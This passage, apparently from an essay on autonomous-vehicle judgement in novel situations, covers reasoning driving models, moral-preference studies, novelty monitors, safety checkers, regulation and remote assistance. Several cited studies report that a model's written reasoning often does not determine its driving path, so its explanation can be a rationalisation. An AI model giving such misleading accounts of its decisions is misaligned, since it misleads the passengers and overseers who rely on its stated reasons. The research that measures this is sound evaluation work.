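Even if the raters did prefer heroism, that wouldn't show that the software had learned bad ethics. Its accuracy score measures agreement with a utilitarian codebook, and someone who thinks a car should never steer at a bystander would grade the software differently. The study is more useful as a warning that a company collecting human judgements must also decide which people to ask and when to overrule them.

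### Images in, reasoning in words, path out

Vision-language-action models add a third source of human knowledge. Their builders first train a network on a vast number of pictures and texts, then teach it to drive. This approach is the best hope for a case like the runaway piano. Perhaps no recorded driver has encountered one, but plenty of people have written about pianos, and a network trained on their writing might be able to use the fact that a loose piano cannot brake.

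NVIDIA has published a detailed account of how its Alpamayo models work.

1. The model converts images from several cameras, together with the car's recent motion, into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. In the paper's example, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. It generates a short text linking a decision to its cause. For example, the text may be that the car should move right within its lane because a stopped truck is blocking the left side.
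3. A second network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts with random values for acceleration and steering and moves them a tenth of the way at a time, in a direction that it calculates from the images, the text and the current values. After ten steps it has 64 pairs of values, which cover about six seconds of driving.

The action expert learns those directions from recorded paths that the training software has mixed with random noise. The rest of the model learns by imitating explanations as well as driving. To write an explanation, an annotator first watches the two seconds before a decision and notes what could have caused it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and labels what the driver did. This order stops people from citing a cause that the driver couldn't yet have seen. After imitation, the model goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasoning,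 a good path, and agreement between the two.

People wrote or checked only about a tenth of the explanations. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, generated most of the rest, and an AI model also grades the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Much of what Alpamayo learns as human reasoning is therefore a language model's guess at why a driver acted.

NVIDIA reports that its 2025 model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version without reasoning. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning improved the quality of its reasoning by 45%, as scored by an AI grader, and the agreement between its reasoning and its planned path by 37%. The model also drove a test car on city streets, taking 99 milliseconds per decision. The percentages are relative improvements that NVIDIA measured itself.

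The models have grown quickly since then. In January 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, which has about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the models bring "humanlike thinking" to rare situations, but adds that they are for training smaller models and don't run in the car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, and NVIDIA opened it to commercial use on 4 August 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) is about fitting such reasoning into a vehicle's available computing power and time.

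Other companies have published similar work. Waymo's EMMA can write out its reasoning before it plans a path, and Waymo reported in 2024 that this improved planning by 6.7%. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions that the reasoning model Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based driving. Wayve tested LINGO-2 on public roads in 2024. The model gives a running commentary as it drives.

New situations might still cause trouble under NVIDIA's labelling scheme. Annotators for the 2025 model had to choose from 15 driving decisions, such as yielding, changing lane or pulling over, and software picked the clips by matching them against 16 kinds of scenario. None of these decisions means "stay put until you know what is under the car". The list of causes was open-ended, so an annotator could have recorded the woman who crouched in front of a Waymo to coax out a cat. But the nearest decision would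 have been yielding to a pedestrian, and a car that is only yielding can go once she steps aside, as the Waymo did.

### Whether the words steer the car

General knowledge helps a driverless car only if it affects how the car steers. A model could generate a sentence about pianos having no brakes and still produce the same path as it would have without it.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that some systems produce text and path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the text may be a rationalisation. In Alpamayo, the path depends partly on the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can also draw on everything else the language model has processed, including the images.

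*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a discouraging early test, in which researchers trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Planning scores fell sharply without data on the car's own motion and its route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) kept each model and scene fixed and edited the model's written reasoning, whereas the previous experiment compared different models. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", then let the model produce a path from the altered text. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison,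 they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked whether each model's unedited path ended on the side its text had stated. The table gives results for three models on the same set of driving scenes.

| Model | Path change after rewriting the decision, as a share of the change after blanking the cameras | Scenes in which the path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|
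| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's path nearly always agreed with its text, yet rewriting the text changed the path less than it did in the other two models. Deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. Most likely, something else, such as the images or the route instruction, determines both the text and the path. A passenger who read the text would find it convincing, but would be wrong to think it explained the driving.

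The Alpamayo figures in the last column are very poor, but the test may understate the models' performance because Manalu and colleagues judged direction only by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a truck moves back afterwards, and on a road that bends to the right it could finish well to the right of where it started. The text edits don't have this problem. They show that Alpamayo-1.5, which had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, responds to the meaning of its reasoning, though much less than to its cameras.

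A weak response to false text can be desirable, since a safe car should ignore an inserted sentence such as "the road is clear" when its cameras show a pedestrian. The researchers' other experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the scene. They erased the object named in a model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in that text.

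In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They used 200 scenes to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Its paths often improved even when an annotator judged that its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The model may have learned to drive better without using its stated reasoning.

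The team then trained a planner with an extra reward for keeping each step consistent with the one before, from the scene to its description, then to the justification, the decision and the path. They tested it on artificial images of rare events. For example, the car should change lane if a fallen tree blocks its way, and carry on if the researchers erase the tree. The planner responded to such changes 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model. This is some of the best evidence that learned reasoning can help in unfamiliar scenes, although the scenes were synthetic and a stronger response isn't always better. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model could pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the words.

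### The Moral Machine and the trolley debate

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no deliberate choices between victims, so researchers who wanted data on such choices had to ask for it. The best-known attempt is *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018). Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors:

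- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- male or female
- high or low social status
- fit or unfit
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- swerving or staying on course

The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people of higher status. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so their answers aren't representative, despite the large number.

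Some of these preferences seem wrong for a car to follow, even if they are common. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features. People also want different things as citizens and as customers. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers.

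In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that driverless-car accidents are a poor match for trolley cases, the thought experiments in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The bystander in a trolley case decides alone and at once, whereas many people design a car's behaviour over years and can take any number of considerations into account. Carmakers must also consider legal and moral responsibility, which the thought experiment sets aside. The bystander knows exactly who will die, while a car has only uncertain estimates.

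Johannes Himmelreich adds in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the assumptions conflict, because the car must have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose whom it hits. He thinks the important ethical choices come up in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Each choice is minor, but a fleet repeats it millions of times. He also thinks that when people reasonably disagree about such choices, they need a political process to settle them, and that a moral theory can't replace it.

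Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). Roughly, he argues that they don't have to be realistic, because their purpose is to isolate the moral considerations relevant to how a car should treat people. Outcomes in real crashes are uncertain, unlike those in trolley cases, but anyone distributing risk must still decide how bad the possible outcomes are. Designing a planner to weigh a passenger's risk against a cyclist's, for example, requires taking a position on whether the two people matter equally.

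Keeling's argument seems right as a defence of trolley cases as a philosophical tool, but it gives much weaker support for using the Moral Machine as training data. A philosopher who uses a trolley case can ask whether an intuition is a prejudice and reject it, but a network trained on 40 million clicks learns the prejudice too. The objections to trolley cases are also more damaging here, because the data contains nothing about uncertainty, slowing down early or checking before moving. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was not choosing between victims, and training it to match the Moral Machine responses perfectly would not have stopped it from moving.

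### Language models and human answers

Language models can answer the same questions without any special training. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios in text form to each of 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. For each of the nine factors, he calculated how much it changed the model's choices on average. He then treated the nine numbers as a point in space and measured its distance from the point for human participants. The distance D fell with model size S as

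D ∝ S^−0.10

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human answers, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially among smaller models. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, though Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for commercial models.

A model whose answers are closer to the human average may not have better judgement. That average includes a preference for people of higher status, so a model that ignored status would score worse. Averaging also erases the differences between countries. Still, the result suggests that models learn a good deal about human moral preferences from text.

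However, a driverless car has to apply what it has learned to camera images, and Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* that images can weaken a model's moral reasoning. They gave six models the same dilemmas as plain text, as a caption the model had written for a picture, and as the picture itself, which also contained the written dilemma. The caption condition shows whether any difference comes from the extra detail or from the image.

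In an experiment on numbers, acting would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With pictures, its rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from rarely acting with text to almost always acting with pictures, no matter how many people it would sacrifice. Most of the models were also more likely to choose an action that benefited the decision-maker when given pictures. In the experiment on numbers, the captions mostly gave results close to those for text, so the image itself seems to cause most of the change there.

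The failure isn't universal. The larger of two Qwen models held up better than the smaller one, and Gemini-2.5-flash was fairly consistent, although it favoured self-interest more than the others in every format. Newer models may have improved further. The pictures resembled scenes from a simple video game, and nobody had trained these models to drive. Still, a company that tests a car's language model with written dilemmas would be unwise to assume the results apply to what the cameras show.

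### From known answers to unknown situations

Everyone who trains a car on human judgement has to assume that a system which matches people on known cases will act well in unknown ones. This is defensible, because driving tests rely on a similar assumption. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour on ordinary streets and, if she passes, lets her drive anywhere in the country without checking how she would respond to unusual hazards.

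A driving examiner already knows a lot about a human candidate. She has a lifetime's experience of heavy objects and other people's distress, so the test only has to show that she can handle a car as well. Critics of the learning view say that nobody is entitled to assume a network has this background. Supporters can reply that training on text and images supplies a good part of it. The two sides disagree about how much of this background a network acquires and whether it affects the driving.

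In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of moving from known cases to new ones. They used a language model to extract key ideas from 131 Confucian classics, then condensed these ideas by hand into ten principles, such as benevolence, propriety and moderation. They built a library of 135 driving situations, each with the relevant principles, some reasoning and an action. For each new scene, their system looks up the three most similar cases and gives them to a language model as guidance.

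In a highway simulator, the system got through 30 consecutive decisions without a collision in 93%, 86% and 72% of runs, depending on the traffic. The best competing system did 8 to 25 percentage points worse. These are good results for a language model in a simulator, but this crash rate would be unacceptable in a human driver. Success was defined as avoiding collisions, so the results can't show whether the car acted with benevolence.

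The look-up measures similarity by the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, so a runaway piano would count as a slow car in the same place. Brown expects machines to make this mistake. The language model might still correct the mistake, but only if the scene description mentioned a piano.

A large network's measure of similarity is much richer, but its builders can't inspect it as easily. Suppose a company finds a thousand recordings in which drivers waited because someone was crouching beside the car, and trains a network until it waits every time. The network may have learned to wait when a person is low down and close to the bumper, or when a person's behaviour suggests that something is wrong. Both rules fit all thousand recordings, but only the second would make the car wait if a man standing upright on the pavement shouted and pointed under it.

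## The view that detecting the unfamiliar and stopping safely is enough

Some people think a driverless car can do without judgement in new situations, as long as it detects that a situation is beyond its abilities and makes itself safe. If a man is shouting and pointing under the car, for example, it may not need to work out what he means. It could register that the scene is strange, stay where it is and leave the rest to someone else.

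Railways have relied on a similar idea since the nineteenth century. A train's air brakes come on whenever the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so nobody has to list everything that could make it drop. If a car worked like this, its makers wouldn't need to anticipate every unfamiliar hazard, such as a runaway piano. But a car has no equivalent measurement of how unfamiliar a situation is. It also lacks the protection that signals give a stopped train from the one behind, and other drivers may not expect it to stop.

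### How a novelty monitor works

A driving network turns each scene into a long list of numbers, called features, on its way to a decision. Scenes that it treats alike end up with similar lists. One kind of novelty monitor measures how far a new scene's features lie from those of the training data. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each feature in units of its normal variation. If the features vary independently, the distance is

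d = √( ((f₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + ((f₂ − μ₂) / σ₂)² + … )

Here f₁ is the new scene's value for the first feature, μ₁ is that feature's average in training, and σ₁ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the value usually varies. The full formula also accounts for features that rise and fall together. Suppose one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A scene with values of 20 and 50 has a distance of 5. A scene with values of 10 and 80 has a distance of only 1.5, even though its second value is 30 away from the average, because that feature varies a lot in ordinary driving.

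Another kind of monitor compares several networks that engineers have trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data taught them what to expect, and to diverge where they are guessing. If M networks make the predictions y₁ to y_M, and ȳ is the average, their disagreement is

u = ( (y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_M − ȳ)² ) / M

Suppose five networks each predict how many metres from the kerb a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Predictions of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 give a disagreement of 0.004, while predictions of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a disagreement of 2. Both sets average one metre, so a planner that used only the average would treat the two pedestrians alike.

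Either score is useless until someone decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. A common method is to run the monitor on n ordinary scenes that it hasn't seen before, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the false alarm rate that the engineers will accept. With 9,999 scenes and an α of 0.001, the threshold is the 9,990th score. Statisticians can prove that a new ordinary scene will then exceed it no more than one time in a thousand, on average.

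The proof assumes that new ordinary scenes come from the same mix as the old ones. A fleet that moves to a city with trams may get far more false alarms, because trams are ordinary there but absent from the 9,999 scenes. The proof also gives no guarantee of how many strange scenes the monitor will catch, which matters most for safety.

### Ten false alarms for each true one

Even a very good monitor runs into trouble when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a robotaxi meets one truly novel event in every 10,000 minutes of driving. Its monitor catches 99% of these events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary minutes. Over 10,000 minutes,

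true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

so there are about ten false alarms for each true one, and an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. These are generous assumptions. A monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute, so if its errors were independent, it could afford only one false alarm in about 600,000 checks.

A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 600 false alarms and 59 true ones daily. If every alarm made the car stop in its lane, the false alarms would cause about 600 needless obstructions a day, and the company would come under pressure to raise the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the obstructions, but the monitor would also miss more of the events it is meant to detect.

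Each car would have a false alarm about every 17 hours of driving. How serious this is depends on what the car does in response. If it only slows down a little and runs a more careful check, hardly anyone will notice.

The daily totals also make the bad days easy to miss, because strange events come in clusters. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time. A fallback that does little harm when one car uses it may do much more when a hundred cars use it at once.

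### Asking a language model whether the scene makes sense

Distance and disagreement are also bad at spotting familiar things in an odd combination. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023) discusses a truck that carries traffic lights as cargo. The car's software can identify both trucks and traffic lights, so it may label everything correctly and still respond to lights that aren't controlling anything. The researchers gave a language model a written description of what the car had detected and asked whether anything in it could cause trouble. Plenty of text describes what trucks carry, so a language model has a fair chance of identifying the lights as cargo.

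But reasoning in words takes seconds, and a car can't wait that long for every image. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Rohan Sinha and colleagues divide the work between a fast check and a slow one.

1. The fast check turns a description of the scene into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored vectors from normal operation. In a simple version, the novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest stored vector, where a cosine similarity of 1 means that the two point in the same direction.
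2. If the score passes the threshold, a larger language model reasons about whether the oddity matters and, if it does, which fallback to use.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner allows only movements that leave every fallback within reach.

As an example of the third step, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and one of its fallbacks is to turn into a lay-by 45 metres ahead. It must slow to 4 m/s to make the turn, which takes 14 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². The language model may take four seconds to answer. If the car keeps its speed, it will have covered 40 metres by then and can no longer make the turn. If it brakes to 5 m/s as soon as the alarm sounds, it will have covered about 24 metres and can still either turn in or drive past. Braking early gives the system time to identify the problem, much as a careful driver gains time by lifting her foot off the accelerator.

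Sinha and colleagues tested the system on small drones and in driving simulations, among other tests. The fast check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about the scene at length, even when it ran on a fairly small language model. The fast check has an advantage because it compares the scene with what the robot normally encounters, whereas a general model relies only on what is unusual in general and may flag something that is routine for this robot.

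The slow check then solves much of the base-rate problem. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones. In 10,000 minutes, an average of 0.5 false alarms and 0.89 true ones remain, so most of the alarms that lead to a fallback are real. But the system now misses 11% of novel events instead of 1%.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Milan Ganai and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that uses slow models during normal operation, before any alarm, to predict what could go wrong and identify places where the robot could retreat. When an alarm comes, the system only has to plan a path to one of those places. It classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow models queried on the spot, and it worked both in simulation and on a real drone.

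These are good ideas, but the evidence for them is thin. A drone over a test area has little traffic near it, and no robotaxi company has published a false alarm rate for such a monitor across millions of miles. The language model also depends on the description it is given, and it can't find anything odd about a person whom the description leaves out. Sinha and colleagues were therefore right to compare a real object detector with perfect labels in their driving tests.

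### Confident and wrong

A monitor of this kind detects unfamiliar scenes, but it can miss dangerous errors because a system can be badly wrong about a scene it classes as familiar. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs they had been trained on. A monitor built on those ratings would have passed the house numbers as familiar.

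Monitors that use distance have a related weakness. A network keeps the features that help with its task and discards the rest. If it learned only to separate vehicles from pedestrians and street furniture, it may give a rolling piano almost the same features as a small van. The measured distance will then be short because the network has discarded the features that make the piano unusual.

Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal a mistake they all make, and shared mistakes are likely if the networks learned from the same recordings. If five networks all place a woman beside the car, their disagreement is zero even if she is underneath it. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had settled on a side impact in much the same way, and Koopman notes that Exponent's investigation identified no hardware or software failure. The only alarm that helped was meant to detect a mechanical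 fault.

So the 99% in the earlier calculation may not mean much. Researchers measure detection on strange scenes they have collected or invented, such as sofas on a motorway. They can't measure it on events that nobody has thought of and that the system confidently misreads, which are the events people want the monitor to catch.

Checking independent sources of evidence against each other seems more promising than relying on a system's own confidence estimate. The Cruise robotaxi had recorded a pedestrian vanishing close to its bumper, an impact, and a camera view of someone's legs. None of these was conclusive, but they were hard to reconcile with there being nobody near the car. Software can check for such conflicts without identifying their cause. Engineers still have to choose which pairs of facts to compare, so the checks catch only the kinds of contradiction they have considered, though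 each comparison covers many situations.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

After detecting something strange, the car has to pick a response. None of the usual ones is safe everywhere.

| Response | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | On most city streets, while the car gathers more evidence | In fast traffic, if drivers behind don't expect it |
| Hold still | After a possible collision, or with people close to the car | On a level crossing, in the path of a fire engine, or with a wheel resting on someone |
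| Stop in lane | When the car can no longer tell what is beside it | On a motorway, or just beyond a bend |
| Pull over | After a fault, if the car can still see well enough to steer | When someone may be under or beside the car |

Slowing down does the most good relative to its drawbacks. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 30 to 20 mph cuts it by more than half. The car can also speed up again if the alarm was false. But slowing down only postpones the choice between the other responses, and that choice depends on what is wrong.

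The main difficulty with this view is that choosing a fallback requires some understanding of the unfamiliar situation, which the view was appealing for seeming to avoid. Smoke across the road might come from a burning car just ahead, in which case the robotaxi should stop, or from a wildfire behind it, in which case stopping could kill the passengers. A monitor that outputs a single novelty score gives the same alarm for both.

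A defender can fairly reply that choosing among four responses is much easier than driving well through the situation. On a city street at low speed, "slow down, then hold still" is right so often that a car could use it as a default and do little damage. This argument is weaker on a freeway, particularly in a work zone where barriers have replaced the shoulder. Someone must also still recognise the exceptions to the default. A company can mark the obvious ones, such as level crossings, on its map, but the wildfire would not be on it.

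The choice still matters after the car has stopped. According to Koopman, one of the Cruise robotaxi's tyres was on the woman's leg when the car made its final stop. Staying still was probably right, since moving a few more inches might have injured her further and rescuers could lift the car. But it wasn't harmless, and a person standing beside the car would have known to call rescuers at once.

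### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can make "stop if in doubt" more dependable by taking the decision away from the planner. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A system has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, and a simple one that performs modestly but engineers can prove safe. A third component selects which one controls the system.

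The deciding component uses a set of recoverable states, R, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Before each step, it predicts where the complex controller's next action would lead. The rule is

if every possible next state lies in R, allow the action, otherwise hand over to the simple controller.

If the car starts in R, and the predictions allow for everything the rest of the world might do, the car never leaves R. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could be a network with billions of parameters.

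Take a robotaxi with 18 metres of clear road ahead. The simple controller responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so from a speed v it needs

0.3v + v² / 12

metres to stop. At 12 m/s that is 15.6 metres, and the checker lets the planner continue. If the planner proposes 14 m/s, the car would need 20.5 metres, so the checker refuses. The formula for a safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can do the same job behind another vehicle, and the layer of software that vets each path in Waymo's cars follows the same general plan.

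The Cruise robotaxi provides modest evidence for the approach. After its software had lost steady track of the pedestrian, the car braked for an unclassified obstacle just ahead. A crude check for anything in the way produced the right response, though too late, when the more sophisticated tracking had failed.

The proof does not establish that the 18 metres are really clear. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one such plan in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once in ten million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous plans come from an error in the scene model, and that the checker misses all of these because it uses the same model. A dangerous plan then gets through about once in 910,000 hours, or eleven times as often. Making the checker's logic perfect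 would barely improve that figure, but giving the checker its own sensors might help more.

A checker also needs somewhere safe to send the car. The simple controller in the example can only brake, which protects whoever is in front but not a passenger about to be hit by a truck from behind. Engineers can add steering and a search for a road shoulder, but each addition makes the controller more complex and the proof harder.

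### What the rules require

The most ambitious rules are not yet law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale will be Regulation No. 185, which could take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations notice of 30 July. A parallel text covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

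The draft's central standard, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that a system must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". In session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says regulators will check this less through pass-or-fail tests than through the company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. This approach is reasonable for unfamiliar situations, which no fixed test can cover, but it depends heavily on the quality of the argument.

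The draft has a gap on fallbacks. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard defines the minimal risk condition, commented in April 2026 that companies would have to report a car's failure to reach a safe stopped state, but not a stop in an unsafe place. The comment, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, adds that the draft doesn't define an unsafe place or require companies to report conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop. On that reading, a car that pulled over while dragging someone could count as having achieved its fallback.

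Draft guidance on the regulation, submitted by Britain, requires a car to have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from people with authority over traffic. GlobalAutoRegs lists "stop after collision" and "move out of way" among the examples. The company may meet the requirement through remote help or by letting the officer drive the car. This would settle many cases like the officer waving traffic through a red light, provided the car notices her.

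China has moved faster. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on the same day as the UN notice and applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if a car requires a person to be ready to take over and that person doesn't respond, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. An older UN regulation, No. 157, was first adopted in 2020 for cars that keep to their lane on motorways, and that version had the car slow down and stop within its lane instead.

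California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as a comprehensive update. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must describe how they will stop after a dangerous failure of the driving system. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, this must include how the cars will move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". The company must also report every recent case in which a car stopped in an active lane and a human had to retrieve or drive it.

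China and California thus both prefer cars to leave the lane. That is sensible when a sensor fails on a busy road, but dangerous after a collision with a pedestrian, because the Cruise robotaxi was trying to leave its lane when it dragged the pedestrian. The duty to report stops in a lane adds to the pressure to move, since a car that waits an hour because somebody might be underneath could be counted as an immobilisation in the company's figures.

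California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also defines a fallback as a response to a malfunction or to leaving the design domain. An unfamiliar situation on a mapped street in good weather may involve neither. The definition of a malfunction includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which a regulator could perhaps stretch to cover confusion. But a system that is confidently wrong doesn't detect that its performance has degraded.

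California requires the safety case to include a section on the car's response after a crash. In it, the company must explain how it will communicate about the crash, support passengers and other people involved, and manage the data. These duties are useful, and Cruise handled communication badly, but none of them concerns whether the car may move. The required recorder must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, whereas the dragging in San Francisco began nearly two seconds after one.

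A rule against moving may still apply indirectly. The company must certify that it designed its cars to comply with the state's Vehicle Code, and the code requires a driver to stop after a crash that injures someone. Presumably a court would expect the car to stay stopped. But a programmer needs to know when the car may move again, and a law written for human drivers could leave that to the driver's common sense.

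Britain similarly combines an old duty with a new framework. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop after an accident that injures another person. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it leaves most of the detail to later regulations. Its standard, like the UN draft's, is an imagined good driver. Such a driver would stop and check, so it would be hard to argue that a car that drove off had met the standard, but that argument would probably take place after someone had been hurt.

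### Whether "stop and stay" is the human reflex

A company needn't wait for regulators to write the rule, which would fit on one line. A plausible version builds on Koopman's condition that a car account for everyone nearby before it moves. After any impact or unexplained disappearance, the car stops and stays stopped until it is known to be clear of people. This seems to be what people accuse robotaxis of lacking.

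The rule has the car do what an attentive driver would have done at that moment on Market Street. The car doesn't need to care about the person or understand what an injury is. Someone who cared wrote the rule, and a machine can follow it even late at night with nobody watching.

The rule less clearly captures how the reflex begins. A driver may stop because of a thud, a scream, or a passer-by's expression without first classifying it. The car needs a list of triggers, and neither an impact nor a vanished person preceded the death of the cat under the Waymo car in San Francisco. A broader trigger, such as "stop and stay whenever a person near the car behaves oddly", would have covered the cat. But people near cars in a busy city behave oddly all day, so this trigger would also bring back the halting that Brown and his colleagues filmed.

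A novelty monitor could supply the broader trigger without a list, and a language model is a natural candidate for noticing that someone is crouching and looking under the bumper. A car about to pull away from the kerb loses little by waiting five more seconds, so the company can set a low threshold for that moment and accept dozens of false alarms for each true one, which would be intolerable at 60 mph. This suggests that engineers should look for the moments when waiting does little harm and set the lowest thresholds for those.

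The reflex also includes what a driver does after stopping. If she has felt a thud, she gets out, looks under the car, talks to whoever is lying there, and phones for an ambulance. Staying still "until it is known to be clear" requires the car to have some way of finding out, and a car with no sensors underneath can wait for an hour without learning whether anyone is there. Cameras under the chassis would help in some cases, but in the rest the car has to wait for a person who can look.

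## The view that a remote human should supply the judgement

The remote worker is usually at a desk hundreds or thousands of miles from the car. Supporters of remote assistance think it is sensible for software to do the ordinary driving and a human to answer the occasional question that needs common sense. If this works, nobody has to program that common sense into the car. For example, a worker who saw a man shouting and pointing under the car would probably understand him at once.

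In February 2026 Waymo told a US Senate committee that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says that three people then contacted him as if the company had been caught doing something wrong. He thinks people should talk openly about a partnership between humans and automated vehicles. Senator Edward Markey was more concerned and sent seven companies a list of questions. The replies, including Interiano's (2026) *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describe the work in unusual detail, although the companies wrote them to reassure a critic.

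### From the car's question to the car's move

The details vary between companies, but an exchange usually goes like this.

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a request. Waymo's cars sometimes do this even when they could confidently carry on. Its workers don't watch particular cars. They wait in a pool, and the system passes each request to someone certified to handle that type.
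2. The worker looks at the scene on a screen. At Zoox, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car intends to do. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives its staff the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin.
3. The worker answers. This may mean replying to a question, approving the car's plan or suggesting another path. For example, a Motional worker might suggest two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.
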